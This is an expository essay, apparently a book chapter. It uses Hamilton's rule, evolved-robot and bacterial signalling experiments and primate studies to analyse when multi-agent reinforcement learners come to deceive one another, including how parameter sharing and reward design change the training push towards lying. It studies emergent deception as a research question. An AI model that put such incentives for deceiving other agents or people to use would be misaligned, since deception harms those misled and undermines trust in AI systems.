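$$rB > C$$

Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives can spread when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. The rule holds because the recipient may carry the gene too. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* repeats a joke by the biologist J.B.S. Haldane, who offered to die for two brothers or eight first cousins. Brothers share half their genes by descent and first cousins an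 eighth, so either trade would exactly break even.

The same rule applies to lying. Suppose a liar gains 1 and the victim loses 2, while honesty leaves both at 0. If the victim's loss is weighted by their relatedness, *r*, the net gain from lying is 1 − 2*r*.

| Victim | *r* | Return to lying |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0 | 1 |
| First cousin | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Half-sibling | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Full sibling | 0.5 | 0 |
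| Clone | 1 | −1 |

Selection favors honesty once *r* exceeds 0.5. Few animals outside a colony of clones are that closely related, so kinship does little to prevent this lie. The threshold is the liar's gain divided by the victim's loss, so kinship does more when the victim has more to lose. If the victim loses ten times what the liar gains, the threshold falls to 0.1, and selection acts against lying even to a first cousin (*r* = 0.125).

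Kinship does almost nothing to deter some lies. In the fruit game, when B always follows, A gains 0.4 from a feint and B loses 0.5, so A would have to be related to B by more than 0.8 for honesty to be the better choice. In the version where the fruit is sometimes too heavy for one agent, lying about a light fruit moves exactly 0.5 from B to A, and no relatedness short of 1 removes A's incentive to lie. Kinship discourages lies that destroy value but has little effect on lies that only transfer it, which include every lie in a zero-sum game.

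Most multi-agent training sets *r* to 0 without anyone having decided to, because each agent learns from its own reward alone. (Agents that run on one shared network are a special case, since they resemble clones in behaviour but usually not in reward.)

### Robots that evolved to signal

The clearest evidence about kinship and honesty comes from simulated robots that evolve over generations and do not learn during their lives. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both sources shone red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time at the food and lost points for time at the poison. Each robot had a ring that could glow blue and a camera to see other robots' rings. A glow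 at the food would help others find it, but only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

Each robot had a 240-bit genome that set the 30 connection strengths in its neural network, which controlled how the robot moved and when it glowed. Starting from random genomes, the researchers bred 500 generations, each from a fifth of the previous one, with mutation and recombination. Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the researchers chose parents either by each robot's own score or by its whole colony's score. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

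Cloned robots selected by their colony's score evolved two kinds of honest signal. In 12 runs they glowed near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they glowed near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Compared with control colonies whose lights did not work, glowing improved foraging for these robots, for clones selected by their own scores, and for unrelated robots selected by their colony's score. It made foraging worse only for unrelated robots selected by their own scores. In all 20 runs with that last group, the robots tended to glow far from the food, and in 17 of them other robots still tended to approach the light.

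Oddly, the deceived robots kept approaching blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots at first glowed at random, and that most of the light was near the food because robots gathered there. Approaching blue light therefore helped them find food. Once robots did this, a robot could draw rivals away by glowing elsewhere. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, which suggests that the deceived robots were slowly evolving a defence.

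Multi-agent training with a separate reward for each agent most resembles the only one of the four combinations that produced deception, in which robots were unrelated and selected individually. Unrelated robots still signalled usefully when selection acted on whole colonies, so honest signalling did not require kinship. A designer who gives all members of a team the same reward creates a similar condition.

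The robots' misleading glow does not quite fit Whiten and Byrne's definition of tactical deception. A baboon that stares at nothing to mislead others is using an act that is usually honest. The unrelated robots had no such honest signal. Their glow had once been informative, but only by accident, and a single robot could not try misleading one rival and then stop doing so with another.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots selected on their individual scores in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They first made the robots glow at random half of the time. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, the area around the food became the brightest part of the arena, and after nine generations the robots reliably approached light. When the researchers let the glowing evolve, light again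 became informative about the food's location until generation 16. Robots at the food then began to turn off their lights, and the light became much less informative over the next 30 generations.

The robots' light never stopped carrying information about where the food was. In the last ten generations, about 62% of robots never glowed at the food, but 11% still glowed there more than half of the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. A robot that glows at the food loses its place only if others respond, and fewer responded as the light became less informative. Each gain in concealment therefore made the next one less valuable, and the population settled into a state where some robots still revealed the food. Humphrey's ratchet is supposed to work the other way, with each gain in cunning making the next one more necessary.

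Most relationships in a primate group fall between the extremes of clones and strangers. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011) evolved 100 groups of eight robots for 500 generations at five levels of relatedness (0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1), with 30 replicates at each level. They always bred from the robots with the best individual scores. They set the intermediate levels by mixing clones with other robots. For instance, in a group of six clones and two strangers, 30 of the 56 possible pairings of a signaller with a receiver match a robot with its own clone, which gives a relatedness of 0.54.

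To measure how reliable the light was, they divided each robot's view into quarters and ranked the quarters by brightness. They then recorded the share of time *w* for which the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on:

$$R=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}},\qquad H=-\sum_{q=1}^{4}w_q\ln w_q$$

*H* is the uncertainty about the food's direction that remains after a receiver sees the light, and its maximum is the logarithm of 4. If the food lies in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, *R* is about 0.32. *R* measures information rather than honesty, so it would be 1 even if the food always lay in the darkest quarter, because a receiver could still find the food by going there.

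The reliability of the robots' signals rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and groups with more reliable signals foraged better (0.84). More closely related robots glowed more at the food and less at the poison or elsewhere. The researchers also evolved robots that could not see blue light, so glowing had no effect on other robots. In those populations, relatedness made no significant difference to foraging. Unrelated robots that could see the light evolved less reliable signals than the robots that could not, and foraged less well. The robots that could not see the light still revealed the food by accident, and selection did not remove this information because no robot could use it, whereas it did remove it among unrelated robots that could see the light.

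Relatedness mattered although it was not part of the robots' scores. A robot that led its clones to food helped copies of its own genome into the next generation, even if it lost its own place. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such mechanism, because an update changes one network in response to one reward, and helping another agent succeed does not spread the helper's behaviour.

The experiment also suggests that counting signals is a poor way to measure honesty. Field biologists often treat the count as a measure of reliability, but among the robots the total amount of glowing had no significant relation to relatedness. More glowing went with worse foraging in groups of unrelated robots and better foraging in groups of clones. A researcher who counted the messages trained agents send would likewise learn little about whether the messages are true.

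### Lower relatedness can produce silence

Honest signalling depends on kinship in living organisms too, but deception need not follow when honest signalling breaks down. In *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling*, Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015) studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases signal molecules and responds to them by producing enzymes that digest the protein around it. Every cell nearby benefits from the enzymes, but each producing cell uses its own resources to make them. The researchers divided each population among ten cultures and started every culture from one, two or ten clones. After a day's growth, they mixed the cultures and picked new founders. They repeated this 20 times, over about 120 generations.

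Signalling and enzyme production rose above the ancestor's level when each culture had one founder, hardly changed with two, and fell with ten. The rise is important evidence because, if signalling had fallen in all the cultures and fastest with ten founders, the cause might have been that selection works more efficiently when more founders contribute to the next generation.

Theory had predicted that coercive strains would evolve at intermediate relatedness. Their cells would signal heavily, so that neighbours made more enzymes, while making few themselves. Popat and colleagues confirmed that this strategy could benefit a cell. When they added artificial signal to a mixed culture, a mutant that made no enzymes gained an even larger advantage over normal cells. Yet no coercive strain evolved. Popat and colleagues suspect this is because cells respond to the signal partly by making more of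 it, so a strain can't easily signal more while responding less.

This makes it harder to predict what training without kin will produce. When common interest was lost, robots in one experiment gave misleading light signals, robots in another stopped lighting up near food, and bacteria in a third experiment signalled less. A neural network has no chemical link between what it sends and how it responds, so the coercive combination of signal and response is probably easier for a trained agent to reach. But an agent that stops communicating hasn't deceived anyone, and a researcher who looks only for a loss of honest signals would count it as deceptive.

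### Kinship written into a reward

Reinforcement learners respond to kinship if their reward includes it. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each of 64 agents a different genotype of six genes with two variants each. The agents played prisoner's dilemmas, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. Each agent's reward also included its opponent's payoff, weighted by the share of genes the two had in common. Agents could recognise their opponents but not see anyone's genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them exceeded *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the kinship term in their reward, they all defected.

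Biologists, however, measure relatedness as genetic similarity above the level expected by chance. Two random genotypes of this kind already share half their genes, so an average pair of agents in this population had a relatedness of about zero. The reward still made them value each other like full siblings, which is more generosity towards non-relatives than natural selection would produce.

In two papers that apply Hamilton's rule to engineered systems, relatedness (*r*) is a design choice that describes how much weight one machine should give to another's benefit. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) derives *r* from agents' tasks and goals. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the rule to machines that accept more risk to protect a more critical neighbour.

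None of this work involves signals that could be false. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, added kinship to a game in which they can be. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the game to explain honest signalling and named it after Sir Philip Sidney, who according to legend gave his water to another wounded soldier. One player, the donor, has water. Only the other player, the beneficiary, knows whether it is thirsty. It can ask for the water, but asking reduces its chance of survival. A donor that keeps the water survives for certain, and one that gives it away survives with probability *U*. Apart from the risk of asking, a beneficiary that gets the water survives for certain. Without the water, a thirsty beneficiary dies and one that is not thirsty survives with probability *V*.

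Maynard Smith had argued that, for suitable values, the stable outcome is honest signalling, in which the beneficiary asks only when thirsty and the donor gives only when asked. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi trained pairs of learning agents on the reward

$$F_i = P_i + rP_j$$

where *P* is a player's own survival. Each pair played 500 rounds, the first 50 of them at random, and the beneficiary could choose a weak or a strong signal. The researchers ran each of three cases 1,000 times.

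| *r* | *U* | *V* | Beneficiary never asks | Donor's most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 83.3% of runs | always keep, 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 46.1% | always give, 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 82.4% | always give, 48.2% |

Honest signalling was not the usual outcome in any case. With the first set of values, the donor kept the water. With the other two, it mostly gave without being asked, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compare to the way some primates help with one another's infants unprompted. The donor was less consistent in the third case because it had less at stake. When the beneficiary isn't thirsty, giving beats keeping by only 0.175 in the third case, compared with 0.62 in the second.

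Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game offers no incentive for honest signalling, but their experiment could hardly have found one. In each learning run the beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so there was no changing fact for a signal to report. The chosen values cause a second problem. A donor that knew the beneficiary's state would give to a thirsty one if *r* > 1 − *U*, and to one that was not thirsty if *r*(1 − *V*) > 1 − *U*. Knowing the state therefore changes the donor's decision only if

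$$r(1-V) < 1-U < r$$

None of the three cases meets this condition. In the first, the donor should keep the water even if its relative is thirsty, and in the other two it should give the water even if its relative isn't thirsty.

Values that do meet it are easy to find, such as *U* = 0.7 and *V* = 0.8. Water is then worth 0.2 to a beneficiary that is not thirsty, and the donor loses 0.3 by giving it away. The return to a false request is 0.2 − 0.3*r*, as in the lying game, and is negative once *r* exceeds two-thirds. Relatives that close would ask honestly even if they lost nothing by asking. Full siblings would ask honestly only if they lost at least 0.05 by asking.

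Kinship still had one real effect on the trained donors, which would never have given anything away if they had learned from their own survival alone. A beneficiary has no reason to feign thirst to a donor that gives unasked, so close kinship can remove the need to lie as well as the benefit of lying. But this kinship was only a number in the reward. The two learners had no common ancestor, and each pair began with empty tables of values.

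*Social value orientation*, an idea from psychology, is another way of making an agent's reward depend on what others get. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle:

$$U_i = R_i - w\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{SVO}}-\theta\bigr|,\qquad \theta=\arctan\frac{\bar R_{-i}}{R_i}$$

*R*ᵢ is the agent's own reward, the barred term is the average reward of the others, and *w* sets how much the split counts in the agent's objective. A target of 0° means all the reward goes to the agent, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means all the reward goes to the others.

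A relative counts each unit of the victim's loss at the same rate, whoever is richer, while an agent with a target angle of 45° counts the loss according to who is ahead. If the agent has 4 and the other player has 8, the lie that gains the agent 1 and takes 2 from the other player leaves them with 5 and 6. That moves the angle closer to the target, from 63° to 50°, so the agent's social preference gives it another reason to lie. If both start with 8, the same lie moves the angle away from 45°, and the preference discourages it.

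McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest. With targets of 0°, the groups earned about 588 in Harvest and −10 in Cleanup. Targets of 45° barely raised these totals (to 666 and 1), while targets of 90° raised them to 1,553 and 564. Much weaker concern for others is enough among real relatives, but it is directed at particular individuals. These agents responded to the average of everyone else's reward and had no reason to treat one companion better than another. They also had no way to send messages, so the study did not test whether this kind of social preference makes agents more truthful.

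### Deception over mates and infants

In many primate groups, high-ranking males have priority with fertile females, so females and lower-ranking males can both gain by mating out of their sight. In *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015) put up screens in the enclosures of two captive groups of rhesus macaques and two of long-tailed macaques to see whether pairs would use them to hide from the alpha (top-ranking) male.

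The macaques almost never used the screens to hide from the alpha male. Of 965 sexual interactions that involved other males, 14 took place near a screen, and eight of those were on the side the alpha male could see. The pairs moved away instead, with both the male and the female about five metres farther from the alpha male than usual. They had reason to move away, because in earlier studies by the same research group, alpha males reacted aggressively to about half of the matings they saw among rhesus macaques and about a quarter among long-tailed macaques.

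Overduin-de Vries and colleagues class this as the simplest level of tactical deception. A macaque can learn from experience that mating at a distance leads to less trouble, without understanding what the alpha male can see. Long-tailed macaques had seemed to understand what others could see in an experiment on competition for food, so it is more surprising that they didn't use the screens to hide mating. One explanation the researchers consider is that hiding a mating requires two animals to coordinate, which is too complicated. They point out that this would count against the social hypothesis of intelligence, since the more complex social situation led to the simpler behaviour.

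Reinforcement learners also learn by trial and error, so an ordinary agent could probably learn the simple tactic of keeping its distance, but it does not mate and so has no occasion to. Other species use more elaborate deception in mating. Geladas suppress their mating calls, male topi antelopes snort false alarms to keep females nearby, and a male mourning cuttlefish can show courtship colours to a female on one side of its body and neutral colours to a rival on the other.

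Infants also create opportunities for deception. Young animals beg from parents who cannot directly feel how hungry they are, and they compete with nest-mates for the same food. Mitri and colleagues cite barn swallow chicks, which beg less intensely among siblings than in broods that include non-siblings. Agents in training have no parents to beg from and no mother who could leave their paternity uncertain.

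In multi-agent training, a designer can replace mates with other rewards, and food that agents can steal is enough for many purposes. Mates are harder to replace because they have interests of their own. Two animals that mate in secret have to agree to do so while a rival is nearby. A game in which two agents compete for food can't reproduce this because there is no third agent to keep a secret from. Larger games can, but only if the designer gives two agents a reason to hide something together.

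### Adding births and deaths

*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) adds population change to training by making the size of a group depend on its success. The agents live on many separate islands and belong to species, and all members of a species share one network. When a species earns well on an island, more of its members start there in the next episode. The total number of individuals stays fixed, so growth on one island means decline on another. The agents have no parents or mates, and the researchers compare the process to migration.

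Crowding helped the agents discover hard-to-find behaviour. In one game, the agents play young clams, which swim until they choose a place to settle and then feed there for the rest of the episode. Settling at once brings a steady reward, and agents that trained alone almost always did so, even with an added reward for curiosity. Richer feeding places lay more than ten steps away. In growing populations, clams that settled side by side interfered with each other's feeding, which pushed some of them outwards until they found the richer places. Long deceptions are also hard to find by chance. Crowding might help agents find them too, provided that every step along the way brings some reward, but the experiments did not test this.

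*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* simulates family life more closely. Its agents move about a grid, eat, attack one another, reproduce and die. At every step, each living agent, including the agent itself, adds to an agent's reward in proportion to the genes they share. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward based on how its relatives are likely to fare afterwards. In one version agents copy themselves, while in the other two adjacent adults produce a child with half of each parent's 32 genes, so two agents can share anywhere from 0 to 32 genes.

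The agents that copied themselves went through four stages. They first learned to survive and to attack anyone they met. Then they began to reproduce, and violence within families rose as relatives met more often. Next they learned to spare their kin and attack others. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their stored food to the family.

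Hamilton's rule predicts this kind of loyalty and sacrifice, but the agents had no way to fake kinship. Each agent's observation included the kinship, age, health and stored food of every agent it could see, so they could not hide how much food they had either. Real animals have to infer such things and can get them wrong, as birds do when they raise a cuckoo chick as their own. In the version with two parents, the agents gathered in one region of the map when fertile, but any fertile agent could breed with any other it stood next to, and no dominant male controlled access to mates.

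Language models have made it possible to simulate families in more detail. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) placed language-model agents in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers who could share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. The program gave every agent the identities of its parents and offspring. Some agents cared only for kin, some for everyone, some for those who reciprocated, and some only for themselves. The selfish type was hard to define, because an agent that cares only about itself has no reason to reproduce, so the researchers had selfish agents produce offspring and then ignore them. These agents did badly over 20 runs.

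Children in this simulation inherit their parents' moral type without mutation, and the prompt describes that type to the model. A selfish agent that lies to its neighbours is following that description. The simulation can show which types prosper, but not whether living with kin makes a dishonest agent honest.

Reproduction need not involve social conflict. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language-model agents reproduced without being instructed to, but in that test they could not attack or share. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) let thousands of agents reproduce and die according to their energy over a million steps, without the resets that are one of the stranger features of training. However, it studied how populations manage a common resource, not what individuals tell one another.

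Births offer a way to get kinship without writing it into a reward. If offspring stay near their parents, relatives meet more often than they would by chance, and selection can favour helping neighbours even if individuals cannot recognise one another. Rosseau and colleagues imitated this pattern with eight communities of eight genetically identical agents that could not tell one another apart. Agents cooperated more when there were fewer links between communities, though here too the researchers had written similarity into the reward.

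Common descent alone is not enough for kin selection to favour honesty. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), new agents inherited mutated prompts from existing ones, and in one condition a single founding lineage supplied 93% of the final agents on average. But kin selection depends on how much more closely two agents are related than the population average. If almost everyone belongs to the same lineage, the victim of a deception is hardly a closer relative than the competitors who would benefit from its loss. Kin selection can favour honesty only if families stay distinct and deal mostly with their own members.

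### How much the missing relatives matter

Kinship has a smaller effect among primates than the example of clones suggests. Primate groups contain both kin and non-kin, and every macaque in Overduin-de Vries and colleagues' study had several possible partners from other maternal lines. Suppose a monkey has 20 companions, of whom two are full siblings, four are half-siblings and 14 are unrelated. If a lie gains the monkey 1 unit of fitness and loses the victim 5, it is worth telling only to individuals with a relatedness below 0.2, which means the 14 unrelated companions. An agent unrelated to all its companions (*r* = 0) would have 20 such targets. If the victim loses only 2, the monkey has no kin-based reason to spare its half-siblings either, so it has 18 targets, nearly as many as the agent.

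The monkey can make these distinctions only if it recognises its relatives and can choose whom to deceive. The robots could do neither, so only the average relatedness of the group mattered. The same is true of some primate deceptions, such as a false alarm, which reaches everyone within earshot. The monkey's average relatedness to its audience is 0.1, so if it gains 1 from the alarm and the others lose 5 in total, its return is still 0.5 (1 − 0.1 × 5). Kinship therefore protects a sibling less from a false alarm than from a deception aimed only at that sibling.

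Kinship also gives animals a reason to lie to outsiders. If a monkey risks 0.2 units of fitness to mislead a stranger and the lie gives its full sibling 1 unit, the monkey's net gain in inclusive fitness is 0.3, because full siblings are related by one half. An agent that maximizes only its own reward would never tell that lie. Training without kin therefore removes some deception along with the honesty that kinship supports. The robot and bacterial experiments don't show how much, because their individuals could not favor relatives over outsiders in this way.

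The absence of kin in multi-agent training probably increases deception overall, especially in situations where a primate's lie would seriously harm a close relative. The increase should be large compared with a colony of clones but modest compared with a primate group that includes both relatives and non-relatives. Unrelated members of such a group already need some other reason to be honest, such as the risk that others will stop returning favours.

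The absence of reproduction reduces deception differently, by removing whole kinds of occasion for it. It doesn't make an agent more honest about food or territory, and a designer who adds something new to compete for restores some of the missing occasions. A trained agent may well deceive more often than a monkey in a given contest over food, but in fewer kinds of situation overall. Simulations with births and families don't yet show how the two effects combine, because they either gave agents nothing to misreport or assigned some of them a character.

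## Agents that share one network

In much multi-agent training, a single neural network chooses the actions of all the agents, including those that compete with one another. Researchers call this parameter sharing, because a network's weights are also called parameters. Primates have no equivalent, and the closest natural case is a colony of clones. When researchers selected cloned robots by their colony's score, the robots evolved honest signals. If identical weights worked like identical genes, agents that share a network would have little reason to deceive each other. Whether weights do work this way depends on how the training algorithm updates them.

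### How one network runs several agents

In the fruit game, A knows where the fruit is and B watches A's first step. With parameter sharing, both agents use the same network. When either agent has to act, the program passes that agent's observation to the network, which returns a probability for each of the agent's possible actions. A and B can still behave differently because they observe different things.

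The network also needs an input that identifies the agent it is acting for, so the program adds a mark to each observation, such as (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. After an episode, the program puts both agents' experiences into one pool. Each entry records what an agent observed, what it did and what reward it received. The learning algorithm draws a sample from the pool and uses it to update the shared weights once. Both agents act on the new weights in the next episode, so each benefits from the other's experiences. The agents in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learn this way. Their pool holds up to 100,000 entries, and each update uses 64 of them.

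Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace parameter sharing back to 1993. They also prove that one network can represent any set of separate policies if the program marks each observation with the agent that received it. The marks ensure that no two agents ever have the same observation, so a single rule can apply A's policy to everything marked A and B's policy to everything marked B. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a rule.

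Two agents that share a network can still observe different things. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, counts parameter sharing among the methods in which agents pool information during training but each acts on its own observations. Agent A can therefore have information that agent B lacks, and could lie to B about it.

### Why researchers share weights, and how far

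Researchers share weights mostly to save data and computing time. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for the data savings, which is that sharing shrinks the set of policies the algorithm has to choose among. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) found it infeasible to train separate networks for 200 agents. They also trained 16 simulated warehouse robots, which got a reward only for delivering a requested shelf of the right colour. With separate networks, the robots' combined return was 0.33, so they had learned almost nothing. With one shared network and a label identifying each robot, it was 21.30. Successful deliveries were rare at first, so a robot learning alone had little to learn from. Sharing a network let it learn from the other robots' deliveries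 too.

Sharing a network should make it easier for agents to learn long deceptions, and in this respect it increases deception. When a baboon discovers a trick by luck, only that baboon learns it, but when one of 16 agents on a shared network does, the update changes the behaviour of all 16.

Sharing one network works less well when agents have to do different jobs. Christianos and colleagues give the example of robots that run a restaurant. The cooks can all learn from one cook how to chop ingredients, but the waiters have almost nothing to learn from the cooks. They propose selective sharing instead. Before the main training begins, a small model learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward. Agents whose observations and rewards the model predicts in the same way form a group, and each group has its own network. Selective sharing raised the warehouse robots' return to 32.27.

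Other methods keep a single network but let agents use it differently. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, assign each type of agent to a different region of the network. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, give all agents the same basic components and let each agent learn which to switch off. When they compared a range of these methods, full sharing did better than separate networks in foraging and simulated battles, where good agents behave much alike, but worse when each agent controlled different limbs of one simulated robot.

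### Whether identical weights make agents kin

In the lying game, a lie gains the liar 1 and costs the victim 2. Suppose that two agents can each lie to the other, with probabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂. Their average rewards are

$$J_1 = x_1 - 2x_2,\qquad J_2 = x_2 - 2x_1$$

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by lying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both lie than if both tell the truth. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) uses the same game with 1 added to every reward.

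If the agents share a network, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the same number *x*, which depends on the shared weights θ. The usual algorithm still credits each agent's actions only with that agent's own reward, and then adds up the results for the two agents:

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial J_i}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx}{d\theta} = (1+1)\,\frac{dx}{d\theta}$$

The push towards lying is +1 per agent, exactly as it would be with separate networks. The gradient of the agents' total reward also contains each agent's effect on the other:

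$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial x_i}+\frac{\partial J_j}{\partial x_i}\right)\frac{dx}{d\theta} = (1-2+1-2)\,\frac{dx}{d\theta},\qquad j\neq i$$

When agents share one network, the net training push on lying is −1 per agent if the update counts both the liar's gain of 1 and the victim's loss of 2. This equals the return to lying to a clone. The usual update leaves out the victim's loss, even though the victim runs on the same weights as the liar.

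A network can learn to harm itself in this way because the update counts the victim's loss against whatever the victim did. Suppose each agent lies half the time, so that the average reward is −0.5, and the algorithm uses the update rule from the fruit game. (*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) applies a version of this rule to the prisoner's dilemma.) If both agents lie, each gets −1, which is below average, so lying becomes less likely. If both are honest, each gets 0, which is above average, so honesty becomes more likely. But if only one lies, the liar gets 1 and the victim gets −2, so the update strengthens the liar's choice to lie and weakens the victim's choice to be honest. These mixed episodes make up half of the total and have three times the effect of the others, so on average the updates make lying more likely.

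If the two agents always made the same choice, there would be no mixed episodes, and the same update would lead to honesty. More generally, if their random choices have a correlation ρ, the push towards lying is 1 − 2ρ. The return to lying to a relative had the same form, 1 − 2*r*. Agents normally make their random choices independently, so ρ is zero however similar their weights are.

Another kind of algorithm changes the weights at random and keeps the changes that raise the reward. If the agents share a network, any change that makes one agent lie more also makes its partner lie more. The agent gains 1 from its own extra lies and loses 2 from its partner's, so the algorithm favours honesty even if it uses only one agent's reward. Cloned robots evolved in much the same way, which may be why their signals were useful even when researchers selected them by individual score.

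| What the algorithm does | Push towards lying, separate networks | Push towards lying, one network |
|---|---|---|
| Credits each action with the agent's own reward | +1 | +1 |
| Credits each action with the total reward | −1 | −1 |
| Tries random changes to one agent's weights and keeps those that raise its own reward | +1 | −1 |

Sharing a network makes a difference only in the last row. The first row describes most multi-agent reinforcement learning with individual rewards. Agents can also share weights without sharing rewards. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training teams of language-model agents, can compute a separate reward for each role even when one model plays them all. The second row applies to the many studies of parameter sharing that use a single team reward. In a zero-sum game, a network trained on the total reward would learn nothing because the total never changes.

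In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) show how much the reward matters. In their game Coins, two players move around a small grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour loses that player 2 points, so the payoffs match those of the lying game. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs by self-play on each player's own reward, and the players learned to take every coin. When they trained players on the sum of both rewards, the players took only coins of their own colour. The cooperative players scored 68 on average with one another, and the selfish ones scored 2. Taking a coin misleads nobody, so the result is about the incentive to harm a partner, not the means of deceiving one.

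In *Social dilemma alleviated by sharing the gains with immediate neighbors*, Wu and Yang (2014) likewise found more cooperation when players in a simulated population passed part of their payoffs to their neighbours.

### Liars and victims that learn together

A network that plays both A and B tells and receives every lie. What it learns as A about when signals are false changes weights that it also uses as B, so its skill at detecting lies might keep pace with its skill at lying. That would suppress crude lies, and any that still worked would have to be subtle.

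Sharing a network also means that a deceptive behavior can't stay rare. If one monkey in a troop of 50 starts to give false alarms half the time, and all 50 call equally often, only 1% of the troop's alarms are false, so the others have little reason to stop listening. If one network runs 50 agents in the same role, an update that makes one agent's alarms false half the time makes half of all the alarms false. The listeners then have every reason to stop trusting the alarms, and enough data to learn to do so. A primate can benefit from deception for a long time because its companions' honest calls keep the others listening, whereas agents in the same role on a shared network all become deceptive together.

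Experience of lying protects a victim only if a lie looks different from the truth. In the version of the fruit game where some fruit is too heavy for one agent, A's signal looks the same whether it is true or false, and B can't see how heavy the fruit is. B therefore can't tell when A is lying, even if the network represents exactly how often A lies. Learning one role can also interfere with learning another. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) measured the updates that different agents contributed to a shared network in a game that required them to act differently, and found that the updates partly cancelled out. Learning to send false signals may therefore make a network worse at responding to signals, or the reverse.

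### A population without individuals

Some primates are more deceptive than others, and their companions can learn which ones. A shared network without marks can't produce such differences, since two agents with the same observation always have the same probability of lying. If each role has a mark, agents can learn to lie in role A and be honest in role B. Terry and colleagues' proof implies that a mark for each individual could in principle allow some agents to be honest and others deceptive, but training often fails to produce this difference.

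Tessera and colleagues tested this with two simple games. One rewards agents for choosing different actions, and the other for choosing the same action. In both, the agents can see everyone's previous actions.

| Average reward with 16 agents | Different actions rewarded | Same action rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| One network, no marks | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| One network, a mark for each agent | 0.13 | 0.55 |

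The marks helped only slightly when the agents had to behave differently. Christianos and colleagues found a similar weakness in a game where each agent has to move to a landmark of its own colour. A shared network with marks did much worse than separate networks once there were three colours, and enlarging it in proportion to the number of colours did not solve the problem. They concluded that the network was large enough but the agents were disrupting one another's learning.

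A network can still lie some of the time, and for many purposes a group whose members all lie sometimes is equivalent to one in which some members always lie. Suppose that one fruit in five is heavy. B does best to trust A's signals as long as A lies about no more than three-quarters of the light fruit. A shared network can reach that limit by making every agent lie about 75% of light fruit, and a population can reach it if three-quarters of its members always lie about light fruit and the rest never do. If B can't tell individuals apart, the two cases are identical, and B earns 0.3 on average.

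If individuals differ in honesty and B can recognise them, B earns 0.6 with an honest partner by trusting it and 0.4 with a habitual liar by going to the bush the liar did not name, which averages 0.45 across the population. The honest partner also earns 0.6 and the recognised liar 0.4, so an honest individual does better than a dishonest one. But when every agent lies at the same rate, B gains nothing by recognising them, and no agent does better by being more honest than the rest. Sharing a network therefore removes one of the rewards for honesty, which increases deception. The effect is small in games where agents couldn't recognise or remember one another anyway.

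The agents also get little practice with agents unlike themselves. Terry and colleagues point out that parameter sharing in competitive games is a simple form of self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. McKee and colleagues observe that most research on mixed-motive games has used either self-play or training in fixed groups, and that both expose an agent to little variety in policies. Chelărescu (2021) writes in *Deception in Social Learning* that most research on agents that can reward each other likewise assumes that all agents have identical or very similar policies, and asks whether an agent with other aims could deceive such a group into trusting it.

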